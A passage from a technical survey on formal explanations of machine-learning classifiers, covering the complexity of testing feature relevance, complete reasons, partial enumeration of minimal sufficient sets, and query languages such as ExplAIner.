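Relevance is harder to test because a program has to find a suitable set. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, show that any sufficient set will do if it stops being sufficient when the feature is removed, even if the set is not minimal. This works because every minimal sufficient set inside it must contain the feature. For 1111, {1,2,3} is sufficient but {2,3} is not, so feature 1 is relevant.

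Huang and colleagues use this to test relevance for monotone classifiers. A SAT solver proposes sets that contain the feature, and the program learns a rule from each failure. To test feature 3 for the instance 1110, it could proceed as follows:

| Proposed set | Sufficient? | Sufficient without feature 3? | Rule for later proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3} | no | | include 1 |
| {1,3} | no | | include 2 |
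| {1,2,3} | yes | yes | leave out 1 or 2 |

No set satisfies all three rules, so feature 3 is not relevant. This search resembles the joint listing procedure, but it stops as soon as it finds one suitable set. In the worst case, it may still need exponentially many proposals.

The cost of testing relevance depends on the model:

| Model | Testing whether a feature is relevant |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial time |
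| Linear model | NP-complete, but fast if the weights are small whole numbers |
| Monotone classifier | NP-complete |
| OBDD | In NP; whether it is NP-hard is open |
| Decision-DNNF | NP-complete |
| Decision set or decision list | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Random forest, boosted trees or neural network | In Σ₂ᵖ |

For a decision tree, the program computes the minimal contrastive sets from the leaves, and the relevant features are those that appear in at least one of these sets. Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that this method also works for numerical features, in time proportional to the number of features times the square of the tree's size.

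*On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* (2022) shows that relevance is in NP whenever a program can find one minimal sufficient set in polynomial time, which gives the NP upper bounds. For monotone classifiers, Huang and colleagues prove hardness with a construction like the one used for listing, in which any unexpected sufficient set describes a satisfying assignment of a formula. They add one feature that must be 1 for the formula to affect the classifier's output, and that feature is relevant exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

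Their hardness proof for decision-DNNFs uses a diagram whose first node checks the target feature. Each occurrence of a variable in the formula has its own feature, and in the instance every occurrence makes its clause true. If the target is 1, the diagram checks that every clause is true. If the target is 0, it outputs 1 when two occurrences give the same variable opposite values. A set that fixes two such occurrences doesn't need the target. The target is therefore relevant only if one can pick a literal from every clause without contradiction, which again means that the formula is satisfiable.

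For linear models, testing whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete when the features' contributions can be large numbers, even though listing has polynomial delay. Suppose four features contribute 6, 10, 14 and 1, and the threshold is 17. The last feature is relevant because 6 and 10 add up to 16, one short of the threshold. With a threshold of 19 it is irrelevant, because no combination of the others adds up to 18. In general, testing relevance means finding contributions that add up to a given target.

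A relevant feature may also matter very little, since it could appear in only one of a million sets. If some inputs cannot occur, a feature can be relevant even if the model doesn't use it. In an example from Cooper and Amgoud, a model outputs 1 when the first of two features is 0, and the first can be 1 only when the second is also 1. For the instance 00, the second feature is sufficient by itself because its value forces the first to be 0. An auditor might want to know about this dependency, but it is a property of the data, not the model.

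### Questions about groups, counts and whole models

An auditor may want to know whether gender and postcode ever occur together in a minimal sufficient set. For decision trees, Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that this question can be answered in polynomial time for groups of features of any fixed size, but the exponent grows with the size of the group. If the group can be any size, the problem is NP-complete.

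They also prove that counting the minimal sufficient sets that contain a given feature is #P-complete, even for decision trees, which makes it as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a formula. The proof starts from counting the minimal hitting sets of a graph and adds two new points joined by an edge. Every minimal hitting set of the new graph contains exactly one of these points, so the number that contain the first equals the number of minimal hitting sets of the original graph. The share of sets containing that point is always ½ in this construction, so the proof shows only that the count is hard to compute. Deciding whether at least some fixed number of sets, such as three, contain the feature takes polynomial time.

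For questions about a whole classifier, a feature is called *useful* if changing it alone alters the output for at least one input. This is equivalent to being necessary for some decision, and also to being relevant to some decision. A relevant feature is useful because, if it is dropped from a minimal sufficient set, some input that matches the original on the rest of the set gets a different output, and restoring the feature's original value in that input changes the output back.

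A classifier is therefore biased, in Darwiche and Hirth's sense, exactly when some protected feature is useful. A SAT solver can check this without listing the sets for any decision, by searching for two inputs that differ only in protected features and get different outputs. Capdevielle and Cifuentes also score each feature by the number of inputs for which it is useful. Computing this score takes quadratic time for decision trees. In the four-feature model, feature 1 affects the output when x₂ is 1 and x₃ and x₄ are not both 1, which is true of six of the sixteen inputs.

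### The complete reason

An analyst with many questions about one decision can store all its minimal sufficient sets in a compact form, as Darwiche and Hirth's complete reason (the statement that at least one of them holds). If the model is already a decision-DNNF circuit, they can build the complete reason in linear time, however many sets there are. (For a decision with output 0, they need a circuit for the negated model.)

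At each decision node, let A be the function below the branch for the instance's value of the tested feature, and B the function below the other branch.

1. Add a third way for the node to output 1, namely that A and B both do.
2. Delete every feature value that differs from the instance.

In the running example, the root checks feature 1. For the instance 1111, A is "x₂, or x₃ and x₄" and B is "x₃ and x₄". After both steps, the root becomes "(x₁ and A) or (A and B)", which simplifies to "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" and gives the two minimal sufficient sets, {1,2} and {3,4}. Without the first step, the deletions would leave only "x₁ and x₂".

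The complete reason can be much shorter than the full list. For example, a model might have twenty pairs of features and require at least one 1 in every pair. For the input with all features equal to 1, the complete reason is "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₃ or x₄) and so on", which contains forty features, while the list contains over a million sets.

To test a set of features, evaluate the circuit with those features set to 1 and the rest set to 0. The result is 1 exactly when the set is sufficient. Several questions then take a single pass:

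- *Is feature i necessary?* Set only i to 0. It is necessary if the result is 0.
- *Does the decision depend on protected features?* Set all of them to 0 and the rest to 1. The decision is biased if the result is 0.

In the running example, if only feature 1 is protected, the result is 1 and the decision is unbiased. If features 1 and 3 are both protected, the result is 0, and changing both features flips the output.

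Darwiche and Hirth also check statements of the form "the decision would stay the same even if this were different, because of that". For the instance 1111, the output would stay 1 even if x₁ were 0, because x₃ and x₄ are 1. To check this, the program sets x₁ to 0, computes the new complete reason and checks that it is exactly "x₃ and x₄".

Sufficiency tests are already fast on the original circuit, so the complete reason does not make these questions much faster to answer. Its main advantage is that it describes one decision separately from the rest of the model, so an auditor can use it to test any set of features without access to the model.

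Relevance is still hard to test with the circuit, because the circuit can be built from a decision-DNNF in linear time and relevance is hard to test for decision-DNNFs. A feature can also appear in the circuit without being relevant. Darwiche and Hirth describe a college applicant, April, whose admission has two minimal sufficient sets: {exam, first-time applicant, grades} and {exam, first-time applicant, work experience}. Her hometown is in neither set but still appears in the circuit.

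### Listing only some of the sets

If the circuit is not available, or the user wants to see actual explanations, a program can list some of the sets and stop. De Colnet and Marquis recommend letting the user decide after each explanation whether to ask for another. Every set found proves that its features are relevant and that the features outside it are not necessary, but a partial list cannot prove that a feature is irrelevant.

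Counts from a partial list are much less reliable, because solvers do not produce the sets in random order. In the twenty-pair model, each feature belongs to exactly half the sets. If a depth-first search starts with the first feature of every pair and changes its choice in the last pair first, its first 1,024 sets cover every combination for the last ten pairs but keep the same choices in the first ten. Ten features therefore score 1, their partners score 0, and only the other twenty have the correct score of ½.

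Running the search longer corrects this very slowly. After the search has listed 524,288 sets, half the total, the first feature of the first pair still scores 1 and its partner 0.

Running the program again with the features in a different order can reveal the bias. Here, the reverse order would give wrong scores to the last ten pairs instead, so the two runs would disagree. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are unbiased, because both runs could miss the same part of the list.

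Scores of 0 and 1 can also be checked exactly. A necessity test shows whether a feature that scores 1 is in every set. A score of 0 is wrong if any minimal contrastive set contains the feature, because the same features occur in both families. The twenty-pair model has only twenty minimal contrastive sets, which the joint listing procedure collects as it runs. These checks would expose all twenty wrong scores, but they cannot correct a score of 0.7 that should be 0.5.

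Another option is to run the deletion procedure many times, each time with the features in a new random order. In the twenty-pair model, each run keeps one random feature from every pair, so a thousand runs would usually estimate a feature's share to within about three percentage points.

However, random orders do not make all sets equally likely in every model. In the earlier linear model with weights 5, 2, 2 and 2 and threshold 5, the minimal sufficient sets are {1} and {2,3,4}. The deletion procedure returns {2,3,4} only if it tries deleting feature 1 first, which happens a quarter of the time. Feature 1 would therefore score about ¾ instead of ½, no matter how many times the program runs.

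Listing the smallest sets first gives readers the shortest explanations. But Arenas and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given set is a smallest one is coNP-hard for decision trees. Short sets can also be unrepresentative of the rest. With weights 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and threshold 9, the smallest set is {1,2}, which omits feature 3 even though all three of the other minimal sufficient sets contain it.

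### Query languages

Each question above has its own algorithm. Arenas and colleagues propose ExplAIner, a language in which users can write many such questions as logical formulas for a general program to answer. ExplAIner works for models with yes/no features and two classes.

They start from an older language, FOIL, and prove that it has two weaknesses. First, it cannot express that a sufficient set has the smallest possible size, even for decision trees. The proof uses models with two blocks of features that output 1 when either block is all 1s. No single FOIL formula can always distinguish blocks of equal length from blocks whose lengths differ by one. Second, FOIL can express questions that cannot be answered with a polynomial number of SAT calls, under standard assumptions.

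ExplAIner adds a way to compare the sizes of sets and limits how formulas can combine "there is a set" with "for every set". Users can still ask whether a feature is necessary or relevant, or whether a set is minimal or smallest. They can also combine conditions, so an auditor could ask whether any sufficient set has no protected features and is no larger than a given set. In the running example, if feature 1 is protected and the given set is {1,2}, the answer is yes, because {3,4} meets both conditions.

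Any fixed question takes a fixed number of SAT calls, however large the model is, but only if sufficiency tests take polynomial time, as they do for decision trees and decision-DNNFs. Random forests and neural networks don't meet this condition unless someone first compiles them into a suitable circuit.

ExplAIner queries return only yes or no. Arenas and colleagues define a related language, Opt-FOIL, for computing an explanation. The user also states which explanations are preferable, and a program can then find a best one with a polynomial number of SAT calls. Counting explanations almost certainly can't be done in either language, since it is #P-complete even for decision trees.

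### Does anyone need the full list?

A full list can be too long to be useful, since a person can't read a million explanations. De Colnet and Marquis note that most applications use only a fraction of a function's prime implicants. When features depend on one another, many of the sets may also be redundant under Cooper and Amgoud's coverage criterion.

The usual reply is that audits need statements about all the sets, and a long partial list without gender cannot prove that no set contains gender. The depth-first search above listed half a million sets before the second feature of the first pair appeared in one.

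The reply is right about what an audit has to prove, but proving it rarely requires listing the minimal sufficient sets. Neither the direct tests for bias nor the relevance test for decision trees needs a list. Even for the tree with hundreds of billions of minimal sufficient sets for one image of a digit, a program could find every relevant pixel without listing any of those sets.

A full list is more worth computing when it is short. For a linear model with large weights, no polynomial-time algorithm can test in general whether a feature is relevant unless P = NP, but if a decision has only fifty minimal sufficient sets, listing them all answers the question quickly. The full list also gives exact attribution scores under any of the competing indices. The direct tests don't provide these scores, and estimates from a partial list can be badly wrong.
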